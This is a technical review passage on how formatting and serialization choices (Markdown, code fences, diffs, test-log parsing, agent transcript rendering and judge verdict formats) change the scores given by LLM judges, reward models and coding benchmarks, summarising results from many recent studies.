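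Several teams have tried to correct the bias without retraining the reward model. Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. They created 500 pairs of answers, each with a Markdown version and the same text with the markup removed. They then found the ten features that responded most consistently to Markdown and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for individual neurons whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or word overlap with the question. They fixed those neurons at their median values and compared the result with an older correction that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it from the score. The table shows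 accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six | None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Average of six | Markdown features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Length effect subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX | Neurons fixed at median | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Zeroing the Markdown features narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to about 30 and lowered the Normal score by one point. Subtracting the length effect raised the Hard score by 30 points but reversed the bias, so the corrected model was much more accurate when the better answer had the plainer style. A higher Hard score alone is therefore poor evidence that a correction works. Fixing the neurons left FsfairX almost unchanged and raised the Hard score of another model, GRM, by only two points.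 Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average internal difference between Markdown and plain answers, which raised the Hard score of one model, Skywork, from 47.3% to 81.5% but lowered its Easy score from 88.9% to 20.8%.

Removing the Markdown before scoring would be a simpler correction for a pipeline that grades finished answers, but it would also remove structure that matters in some answers, such as code indentation or table columns.

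### Newer judges

RAND and Soumik tested only judges from 2025 or earlier, and Soumik collected the verdicts between April and June 2025. The results may not apply to current models, because some known biases of LLM judges have weakened. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two older ones. The 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, whereas several earlier studies had found that LLM judges did. The paper compares nine biases, but formatting is not one of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but its bias audit reports only position and verbosity bias.

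In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) tested how formatting affects three LLM judges from 2026. The judges saw the same correct answer twice, once as plain text and once with a Markdown bullet in front of it, and had to say which was more faithful to the source text. The table shows how often each judge picked the version with the bullet. Short answers have one or two words, and long ones have at least 16.

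| Judge | Short, English | Short, Turkish | Long, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

On this evidence, newer judges still react to formatting, but in different ways. GLM-5.2 favored the bulleted version throughout, Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched from the plain version to the bulleted one as the answers got longer. A correction that works for one judge could make another worse, and a test on short answers may not predict how a judge treats long ones.

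The design has a weakness that Soumik's mirrored pairs avoid. The two versions always appeared in the same order, and the judge had to choose A or B, even if it saw a tie. A judge that has no preference between two nearly identical answers and always picks the same position will score close to 0% or 100%. Gemini's 0% may therefore reflect the order of the answers rather than a dislike of bullets. The shift in DeepSeek's choices is harder to explain this way, although its long and short Turkish answers also came from different models. One produced mostly long texts, and the other produced fragments because of a mistake in the experiment.

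Ballı accidentally applied the judges' five-token reply limit to the model that wrote many of the Turkish test answers, cutting those answers off after about two words. The mistake created a 32-point gap between GLM's accuracy in Turkish and in English. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500, and it disappeared once the limit was corrected. Only reading the test answers by hand revealed the problem, and Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before computing any statistics.

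## Code as text, as a patch and as a running program

A pipeline can grade a program by running it, which it can't do with an essay or a table. Tests check what the program does, not how it looks, so two correct programs with different spacing or variable names both pass. In this kind of grading, encoding matters when the pipeline turns a model's reply into a runnable file and when it reads the test results. When an LLM judge reads the code instead, the names, comments and layout are all part of its input.

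### From a reply to a program

Chat models usually put code inside a Markdown code fence, a line of three backticks before the code and another after it. Python can't parse the backticks, so if the pipeline saves the whole reply as a program, even correct code fails with a syntax error. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports this problem with the model Dream 7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests. Dream's raw replies scored about 8% below the published result, and extracting the code cut the gap to under 2%.

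Fences can also distort a comparison if one model writes more of them than another. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train models to correct errors in code. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, the trained model often filled a blank first line with a fence, which narrowed its measured lead over the base model.

Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extraction more broadly in *CodeTransBenchmark*. They had eight open models translate programs between languages and applied four extraction rules to the translations. One rule deletes only the fences, and another also deletes known opening phrases. A third, stricter rule keeps only the code in a fence labelled with the target language. Their own rule scores each line, adding points for features such as keywords and subtracting them for bullet points and typical explanatory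 phrases. The table shows the percentage of translations from five of the models that passed their tests.

| Model | Delete fences | Delete fences and phrases | Labelled fence only | Score each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 56.3 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.4 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| Mixtral | 15.6 | 21.5 | 5.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Mistral | 4.1 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 8.5 |

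Codestral came slightly behind Dolphin-Mixtral under the simplest rule and scored about twice as high under the other three. Llama 3 scored zero under the strict rule, which assumed that code would directly follow the opening fence at the end of the prompt. Some models began with a remark instead. Line scoring raised the average over all eight models from 13.9% to 21.2%, and Codestral accounts for more than half of that gain. The researchers' pipeline also renames the main class of a Java program to match its file name, so some of the gain may come from repairing code. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so current frontier models may show smaller gaps.

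Even when a fence is correctly labelled, the code inside it may contain another fence, as in a program that prints a Markdown document. An extractor that reads up to the next line of three backticks then returns only part of the program. *LatentMD* (2026) gave nine models prompts that were likely to produce nested fences. Fence boundaries were wrong in 55.6% of replies when the prompt asked for raw Markdown source in a document, and in 11.1% when it asked for a tutorial on fenced code blocks. Because these prompts were likely to cause the problem, the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs with ordinary coding questions.

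*NovelAPIBench* (2026) states its extraction rule in full, so others can reproduce it. The pipeline removes the reasoning and takes the longest block labelled as Python that parses, then falls back on other blocks and on unfenced text. A reply with no extractable code counts as empty. The rule's weakness is that a model that writes a long first draft and then a shorter corrected version will be graded on the draft.

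### Indentation, escaping and stop sequences

Many code benchmarks supply the first line of a function and ask the model for the rest:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s
```

A common clean-up step deletes spaces at the start and end of a reply. If the reply starts with an indented line such as `s = 0`, this step would remove the four spaces before it and leave the later lines indented, so Python would reject a correct answer. If a pipeline loses all the indentation, no program can restore it with certainty. For example, `return s` could belong after the summing loop or inside it, where the function would return after adding one number. Java marks structure with braces, so the same loss does no harm.

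The pipeline in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) removes fences and prose, corrects inconsistent indentation, and then runs Python's own parser, recording code that doesn't parse as a syntax failure. This check can't detect a repair that changes the code's meaning but leaves it valid.

Escaping errors can break code when a prompt asks for it inside JSON. A JSON string can't contain a real line break, so a two-line function has to appear as `"def f(x):\n    return x"`, and the JSON parser turns `\n` back into a line break. Some models escape the line break twice and write `\\n`, which the parser turns into a backslash followed by the letter n, so Python receives a single invalid line. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ and found that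 double escaping led to pass rates near zero unless the pipeline corrected it.

Replacing every literal `\n` with a line break would break valid Python such as `"\n".join(lines)`, where the backslash and n are intentional. A safer pipeline makes the replacement only when the code doesn't parse without it. Jadhav and colleagues recorded which extraction method succeeded for each reply, so that they could separate formatting failures from wrong programs.

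Their main results are about how asking for JSON in the prompt can change the program a model writes, which better extraction can't undo. For GPT-4o-mini, combining JSON with an expert persona and mildly urgent wording lowered the pass rate by 12.2 points more than the separate effects predicted. The reasoning model o3-mini did better when the prompt required structured output.

A stop sequence is a string that makes the harness end generation when the model produces it. To keep a model from writing unrelated functions after the one requested, a harness might stop at any new line that begins with `def`. A solution with a helper function below the main one would then lose the helper and crash. If the stop sequence is three backticks and the model opens with a code fence, the output is empty. The first-newline rule in RedSage-Bench has the same kind of fault. Re-scoring can't recover the missing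 text, because the model never wrote it. *Accelerated Sampling* instead applied its stop phrases to finished outputs when measuring efficiency, which leaves the full text available for re-scoring.

### Patches and test logs

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives a model a real bug report and the project's code. The harness applies the model's patch and runs the project's tests. Some tests must change from failing to passing, and others must keep passing. A patch in the standard "unified diff" format looks like this:

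```diff
@@ -10,3 +10,3 @@
 def area(w, h):
-    return w + h
+    return w * h
 print(area(2, 3))
```

The header gives the position of the change and the number of lines in that section before and after it, and the unmarked lines show where the change belongs. If the model writes 4 instead of 3 in the header, or copies an unmarked line with different spacing, the standard tool `git apply` normally rejects the patch, so the tests never run on the change even though the correction to the code is right.

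*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) reports a run of an 8-billion-parameter model on ten SWE-bench tasks. At first, the model's patches failed at `git apply`. When the researchers added a step to reject malformed patches before `git apply`, empty submissions replaced the errors. Only one patch reached the tests, and it failed them. The researchers conclude that the model can't write diffs well enough for this benchmark. The run doesn't show whether the model could have fixed the bugs by rewriting whole files.

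Harness designers can avoid malformed patches by not asking the model for a diff. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) lets agents edit files and has a program compute the difference between the initial and final versions. Where models do write diffs, harnesses can apply them more or less strictly. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes a method that, when no exact match exists, looks for a plausible location by gradually ignoring differences in whitespace and blank lines. The same stored patch could therefore fail in a strict harness and pass in a lenient one. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that frontier models handled diffs well on its tasks, so malformed patches are probably a bigger problem for small models.

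The harness also has to read the test results from text. *UTBoost* (2025) found that SWE-bench's log parser had mistaken a description, "Tests altering of the primary key.", for a test name. A corrected parser changed the lists of required tests for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It also exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that the original pipeline had passed. Most of the encoding errors above caused correct answers to lose credit, but these parsing errors let wrong patches pass, probably because a test that the parser can't identify can't count against a patch.

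Running known-correct patches through an evaluator is a simple way to check all of these steps. When *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) did this with its own SWE-bench evaluator, 23 of 50 tasks failed. One cause was that the evaluator read colored terminal output as plain text, although color codes add characters around the words. After the researchers switched to a structured XML report and loosened the matching of test names, every affected task passed.

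When working tests run on a patch, the verdicts are very stable. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) compared local scores with official ones for identical patches in three sets of results. The scores agreed on all 305 patches in one set, all 430 in another and 1,522 of 1,523 in the third. The comparison leaves out 691 patches with no clear local score.

### When an LLM judge reads the code

Some evaluators use judges because they have no tests, or because tests can't measure what they want to know. The benchmark *BuggyMLE* (2026), for example, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read code diffs and decide whether a patch fixed the real cause of a bug, since a score can recover for other reasons.

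Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether judges change their verdicts when a program looks different but behaves the same. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong human solution, and removed all comments. Six judges labelled each program correct or incorrect, given only the program and the task description. The researchers then made one of six changes to the program. Four added comments that called the code correct, credited an expert, credited a beginner or described the wrong task. The other two replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings or inserted a function that the program never calls.

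The table shows the percentage of correct Python programs that two of the judges labelled correct and the percentage of wrong ones that they labelled incorrect.

| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 80.7 |
| "Correct code" comment | 92.2 | 51.0 | 82.8 | 65.3 |
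| Expert comment | 84.6 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 81.3 |
| Random variable names | 87.3 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Beginner comment | 79.6 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 86.8 |
| Wrong-task comment | 60.5 | 82.5 | 48.7 | 85.5 |
| Unused function | 77.7 | 67.2 | 60.7 | 80.2 |

A change that makes a judge more lenient raises its accuracy on correct programs and lowers it on wrong ones. The "correct code" comment made all six judges more lenient in all five languages. Comments about the wrong task nearly always made judges stricter and caused an average shift of 15.3 points. Random names made judges more lenient in 80% of cases and caused an average shift of 4.3 points. The unused function caused an average shift of 3.1 points with no clear direction. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random variation between runs adds to them, although the researchers averaged three runs for the judges they couldn't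 run themselves.

They then varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 characters, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Python programs. One-character names made the judge stricter than the original names did. Longer names made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. With 24 characters, it accepted 84.3% of correct programs instead of 79.7%, but caught 51.8% of wrong ones instead of 63.5%. One would expect a careful human reader to become stricter, since long random names are harder to follow. Adding more unused functions had a similar effect to lengthening the names. With eight of them, the judge accepted 89.3% of correct programs and caught 46.7% of wrong ones.

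Asking the judge to write test cases and reason through them before giving its verdict reduced the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points. But it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept the code identical and changed only a note in the judge's prompt. Three judges chose between a correct and a wrong candidate in 5,352 pairs covering code generation, code repair and test writing. The notes always described candidate A favorably or drew attention to its style. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation.

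| Note about candidate A | A is correct | B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose A about 92% of the time, whichever program was correct. An evaluator who always put the correct program first would have mistaken this for a large gain in accuracy.

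Zhao and colleagues tested the third judge, a GPT model, only with the correct program in position A. On test writing, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.0% when the note said that A had "rich formatting and engaging trivia". (The paper's introduction gives 62.5% for this note, but in the results that figure belongs to a note naming the model that wrote A.)

The researchers also sent each pair to the judges twice without any note. The GPT judge repeated its choice on 85% of code-generation pairs, 93% of repair pairs and 70% of test-writing pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its choice on only 50% of test-writing pairs, the rate expected by chance. Adding the note about tone raised this to 81% but did not make its choices more accurate.

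None of this evidence concerns pure re-encoding of code. Moon and colleagues added comments, names or functions, and say they did not study indentation or whitespace. Zhao and colleagues changed only claims about the code. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) makes layout-only changes, such as splitting the longest line in two, but uses them to test code completion rather than grading. The RAND tests of spacing and indentation used prose.

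This gap would be easy to fill. Researchers could use an automatic formatter to change a program's layout without changing its behavior, then check the judge's verdicts against the existing tests. They could also add or remove the code fence, or present the same change as a whole file and as a diff. For a fair comparison, the judge would need the original file in both cases, because a diff omits most of the unchanged code.

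### Correctness and quality

As with Markdown in prose answers, a judge can fairly consider names, comments and layout when grading quality, but not correctness. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, asked nine models to rate the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. Each model rated the original and three altered versions of each class ten times, for 4,320 ratings in total.

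Replacing the names of variables and methods with words such as "potato" and "parsley" lowered 96 of the 108 average scores and raised none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut its scores by between 20% and 78%, while GPT-4o cut them by at most 28%. Complaints about poor names in the models' explanations rose from 4 to 890. Removing comments lowered only about 40 of the average scores and raised nine. Fixing style problems flagged by the code-checking tool SonarQube had little consistent effect. Repeated ratings differed in only 47 of the 432 combinations of model, class and version, so random variation can't explain the large drops after renaming.

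These judges were right to lower their scores, because a human reader would also find a program full of vegetable names hard to follow. SonarQube reported no change, which shows that an LLM judge can detect naming faults that fixed rules miss.

Moon and colleagues, by contrast, asked the judges only whether the program did what the task required, and consistently renaming a variable can't change that. The judges mostly became more favorable when random letters replaced meaningful names, which would be wrong even as a judgment of quality. If a prompt calls for one overall score, a drop after renaming could be a fair mark for readability or an error about correctness. To tell these apart, evaluators need to ask for separate scores.

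## Agent transcripts rendered for a judge

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a command line, over many steps. Its software stores the run as a list of messages, called a transcript, trajectory or trace. Each message has a role (user, agent or tool) and some text. When the agent calls a tool, the tool's name and arguments often go into a separate field, and the result comes back as a new message. Unlike source code, a transcript usually isn't already text, so a program called a renderer has to turn it into a prompt before an LLM judge can grade it.

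### Choices in rendering

Renderers can produce different strings even for a single tool call. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) prints a weather lookup in two formats. The compact format is a single line, `[1] get_weather(city='Paris', units='metric') -> 15C, partly cloudy`. The full format puts the agent's reasoning, the call and the result on separate labelled lines, and its result also includes a 30% chance of rain. If the user had asked about an umbrella, a judge could check the answer only with the full format. The paper doesn't compare how judges grade the two.

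Designers also choose the order of the parts, the role labels and the syntax. One prompt can mix several encodings, for example by listing the available tools in JSON and writing the agent's calls like lines of Python. When transcripts are long, designers must decide what to cut. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) avoids some of the cutting by giving its judge tools to look things up in the transcript. A script in *Our Own Jev* (2026) instead reduces each session to the first 200 characters of the request and a few facts, such as the number of errors and whether the agent ran any tests. The model that supplied the reference labels read the same summary, so agreement with those labels can't show what the summary left out.

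### A renderer that dropped the tool calls

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a renderer that copied the text of each message but not the tool-call field. Agents often leave the text empty when they call a tool, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank. The rendered files still matched their recorded hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's bytes), because a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded.

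The researchers restored the calls and had five judges assess both versions. The 60 steps came from 30 runs, one wrong and one correct step from each. Each judge assessed every version twice, and the table counts a step as flagged only if the judge called it an error both times. In this experiment, the transcript stops at the step being judged.

| Judge | Calls missing: wrong steps flagged | Calls missing: correct steps flagged | Calls restored: wrong steps flagged | Calls restored: correct steps flagged |
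|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 17 | 19 | 7 |

All five judges separated wrong steps from correct ones better when they could see the calls. When the calls were missing, Claude Opus 5 answered at least once for every blank step that it couldn't decide. The other four sometimes abstained too, but each also flagged between 7 and 22 of the 27 correct blank steps.

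The missing calls also produced a misleading result in a test of whether a judge flags more errors when it sees the rest of the run. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15 more wrong steps and two more correct ones when it saw the whole run, a difference of 13. With the calls restored, the difference was 2. The later messages had probably helped the judge work out what happened in the blank steps, and they added little once the calls were visible.

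This is the most direct comparison of two text renderings of the same runs, but it covers only 30 runs. The two versions also differ in content, so the comparison measures the effect of losing information, not of encoding the same information differently. Xia and colleagues also cite AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent transcripts with expert labels, as evidence that how a transcript is represented affects how well judges agree with experts.

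### Recall on faults the judge can't see

A judge that flags blank steps will flag some real errors by luck. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, proposes a measure that exposes this. It requires pairs of runs, each consisting of a correct run and a copy with one fault added:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct one, and 0 if it can't tell the two kinds of run apart, even if it flags most of the faulty ones.

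The experiment uses a simulated refund desk where a scripted agent always follows the procedure. A program made 300 faulty runs by changing one step at a time, and adding the 100 correct runs gives 400 labelled runs. Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply unchanged. Two Qwen2.5 14B judges then looked for faults. One received only the request and the final reply. The other received every step, with one line each for the agent's reasoning, the call and the result, and had to check each step against the procedure.

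| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented product code | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refund without eligibility check | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped too early | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
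| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

For the four faults that don't change the reply, the reply-only judge received the same prompt for the faulty run as for the correct one, so its recall of 34% to 76% on these faults is just the rate at which it flags the correct originals. That rate depends on the type of request. The judge flagged 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Faults that can occur only where a refund is due therefore appear easier to detect. The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

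These two judges differed in what they saw and in what they had to do, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations with the same model.

| Judge sees | Instruction | Faults that leave the reply unchanged | Faults that change the reply | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.60 | 0% |
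| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.53 | 0% |

When a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge needed to see the agent's steps to detect it, whichever instruction it was given. With the steps shown, its paired discrimination was +0.69 when it was told to judge only the reply and +1.00 when it was told to check each step. Under both instructions, it caught all 100 refunds with a missing check or a wrong amount. The difference came from the other two fault types, where the judge caught 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tools when told to judge only the reply.

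For faults that change the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference when the judge had to check each step. The step-checking judge also largely failed to check the reply itself. It caught an invented promise of a voucher all eight times, but only one of the 42 other invented promises, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription.

With the same model weights, prompt and temperature of zero, a newer version of the software that runs the model lowered the reply-only judge's recall on the four hidden faults from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge's paired discrimination remained at zero. In another test, the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it 99% recall and a paired discrimination of −0.01.

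The scores may not transfer to stronger judges or more varied work. In 60 runs with Qwen2.5 14B as the agent, every fault the rule checker found was an early stop. None of the agent's replies matched the scripted ones exactly, so real faults may leave more traces in the reply than the scripted faults did.

### Fitting a long transcript into a budget

Some transcripts are too long or too expensive to send to a judge in full. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, present LiteTrajEval, a system that Huawei uses to find where an agent's run went wrong. It gives the judge at most 50,000 characters of transcript. A program prepares the text without calling a language model:

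1. It converts the run to a common format with the task, the final output and a list of steps. Rules that a language model wrote in advance mark some step outputs as warnings or errors, and the rest count as normal.
2. It rewrites structured tool results more compactly, for example by converting JSON to TOON, a notation that uses fewer tokens.
3. It replaces text that repeats an earlier output with a short reference. The step's input stays, so the judge can still see that the agent repeated a call.
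4. If the transcript is still too long, it shortens the longest normal outputs first, then warnings, then errors. Each status has a minimum length, which is greatest for errors.
5. Within each shortened output, it selects the passages to keep.

Suppose two normal outputs have 9,000 and 4,000 characters, an error has 5,000, and there is room for 10,000. The program first cuts the longer normal output to 4,000 and then cuts both to 2,500, leaving the error intact.

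To select passages, it repeatedly picks the passage u with the highest value of

λ × sim(u, a) − (1 − λ) × max sim(u, v)

Here a is text from the task and the step's input, v ranges over the passages already selected, sim measures similarity, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula favors passages that are relevant to the task and don't repeat each other. It could drop an unexpected error message that shares little with the task, unless a rule has already marked the output as an error and protected it.

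A single call to the judge then returns the steps it considers failures. Phan and colleagues compared the system with AgentRx, which makes several calls per run, on 73 failed runs in which people had marked the failures. These include Magentic-One runs, which involve general tasks for a team of agents, and τ-retail runs, which involve customer service. A run counts as detected if the system names at least one failing step. A marked failure in a detected run counts as located if the system names a step within three steps of it.

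| System | Magentic-One: detected | Magentic-One: located | τ-retail: detected | τ-retail: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx with GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 45.4% | 86.2% | 59.2% |
| LiteTrajEval with GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 82.1% |
| LiteTrajEval's rules, without a judge | 56.8% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 54.5% |

LiteTrajEval cost about a sixth as much as AgentRx with the same judge model. But Phan and colleagues didn't test it without compaction, without removing repeats or without the cuts. The variant without a judge shows only that the rules can't replace one. The two full systems also differ in their prompts and number of calls, so the table doesn't show how much the serialization contributed.

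The cuts in steps 4 and 5 probably explain little of the gain on τ-retail, where the average transcript had 35,870 characters and already fit the budget. They could matter more on Magentic-One, where the longest transcript had 360,899 characters. The measure of located failures doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a system that names more steps has an advantage. In the one example the paper prints, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx named one. All the runs were failures, so the comparison doesn't show how often either system would flag a successful run.

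Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested the effect of transcript length by having judges decide whether 931 phone-agent runs had succeeded and comparing the verdicts with human labels. Showing 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by about 2 to 7 points, depending on the model. More screenshots didn't always help, though. With the total number of pixels fixed, GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 and 86.7% with 192 smaller ones. Including the agent's reasoning added about 1.6 points for GPT-5-mini.

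A weaker judge may grade more accurately when it sees less of the run. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate with only the final screenshot than with the raw screenshots and actions from the whole run.

### One step at a time or the whole run

A renderer can also split a transcript across several calls, and the best way to split it can depend on what the judge has to find. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared three ways of showing a judge the same logs from teams of agents. Judges that saw the whole log at once were best at naming the agent responsible for a failure, and judges that read it one step at a time were best at naming the step where it went wrong. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the log, came second on both tasks.

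In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried three judge designs for a benchmark of desktop tasks. The judge must decide which subgoal each step of a run serves, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it. In the first design, the judge got a separate prompt for every pair of step and subgoal. A typical run has 55 steps and nine subgoals, so matching steps to subgoals alone takes about 500 calls. The second design used one prompt per step, in order, and included which subgoals the earlier steps had served. The final design put the whole run into one call and moved each screenshot from before the agent's reasoning and action to after them. In all cases the researchers drew the action on the screenshot, because coordinates such as `click(125, 61)` are hard to interpret alone.

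They report accuracy only for the final design, so the effect of these changes on the verdicts is unknown. They say they switched because of the number of calls, the delay and the repeated use of the same information. The final design also restricts the choice of judge, because a request with hundreds of screenshots can reach 500 megabytes and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. The best of these models nearly matched people at identifying the subgoal (an F1 of 97.0 against 98.4) but was much worse at deciding whether it was feasible (61.9 against 91.6).

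*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) uses a smaller unit: its judges assess one model call at a time and see only what came before it, as a monitor would during a live run. A judge may therefore object to a step that later turns out to be reasonable. The prompt partly compensates by telling the judge to assume the agent will do what it has just promised, unless the run is ending. People then review the errors the judges flagged, with the whole run in view.

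The reviewers rejected 16% of the errors flagged by GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort and 41% of those flagged by the same model with low effort. Both settings used the same rendering, so the gap comes from the judge. The researchers didn't give any judge the whole run, so the results don't show how many of the rejected errors were due to the missing context. They also reviewed only flagged errors, so the results don't show how many errors the judges missed.

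### Edited transcripts

Dev and colleagues, who tested the effect of layout on prose, also tested judges on 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. A language model edited the agent's messages so that the transcript violated the grading rubric in one test and satisfied it in the other. The table shows how many of the 16 verdicts matched the intended label.

| Judge | Edited to violate the rubric | Edited to satisfy the rubric |
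|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed more of the planted violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the corrected transcripts. Each test had 16 items, and each difference was three transcripts. Human reviewers also had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts in the first test, mainly because GPT-4o's safety restrictions interfered with its edits.

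These edits change what the agent did, so a good judge should change its verdict. The harness has no test that changes only a transcript's layout. The other experiments here vary how much of a run the judge sees, how the run is divided, or what the judge has to do. None gives a judge the same messages, calls and results once as JSON and once as labelled text, so the size of any effect from encoding alone is unknown.

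## The format of the judge's own verdict

In a pipeline with an LLM judge, the judge's reply is the last thing to be serialized. Evaluators decide whether the judge explains its verdict, whether it answers with a label, a number, or a yes or no, and how a program parses the reply. Researchers have tested these choices more directly than the rendering of transcripts, because they can keep the graded answers fixed and change only the judge's instructions.

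### Eight sets of instructions for one judge

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers under eight sets of instructions. The answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini and responded to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks models by asking a judge which of two answers is better. The eight setups combine three choices:

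- The judge either uses Arena-Hard's own criteria, such as helpfulness and conciseness, or puts accuracy first.
- It either reasons before giving a label or gives the label alone.
- The prompt either says nothing about the type of task or describes it as coding assistance.

The default setup uses Arena-Hard's criteria, asks for reasoning and gives no description. In every setup, the judge chooses one of five labels, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". It sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Yorke converts the labels to numbers from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor GPT-4.1 mini, and averages the two to get s. GPT-4.1 mini wins the prompt when s is positive, loses when it is negative and ties when it is zero. The overall score is 50 + 25 × the mean of s, so 50 means the two models are even.

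Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, all on one day, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero, which makes the model pick its most probable token every time. Hosted models still vary a little between identical calls. The default setup scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, a range of about one point, but on average 21.2% of outcomes differed between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled in the score. Even one point can matter on a crowded leaderboard. When scored by Arena-Hard's own method against 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

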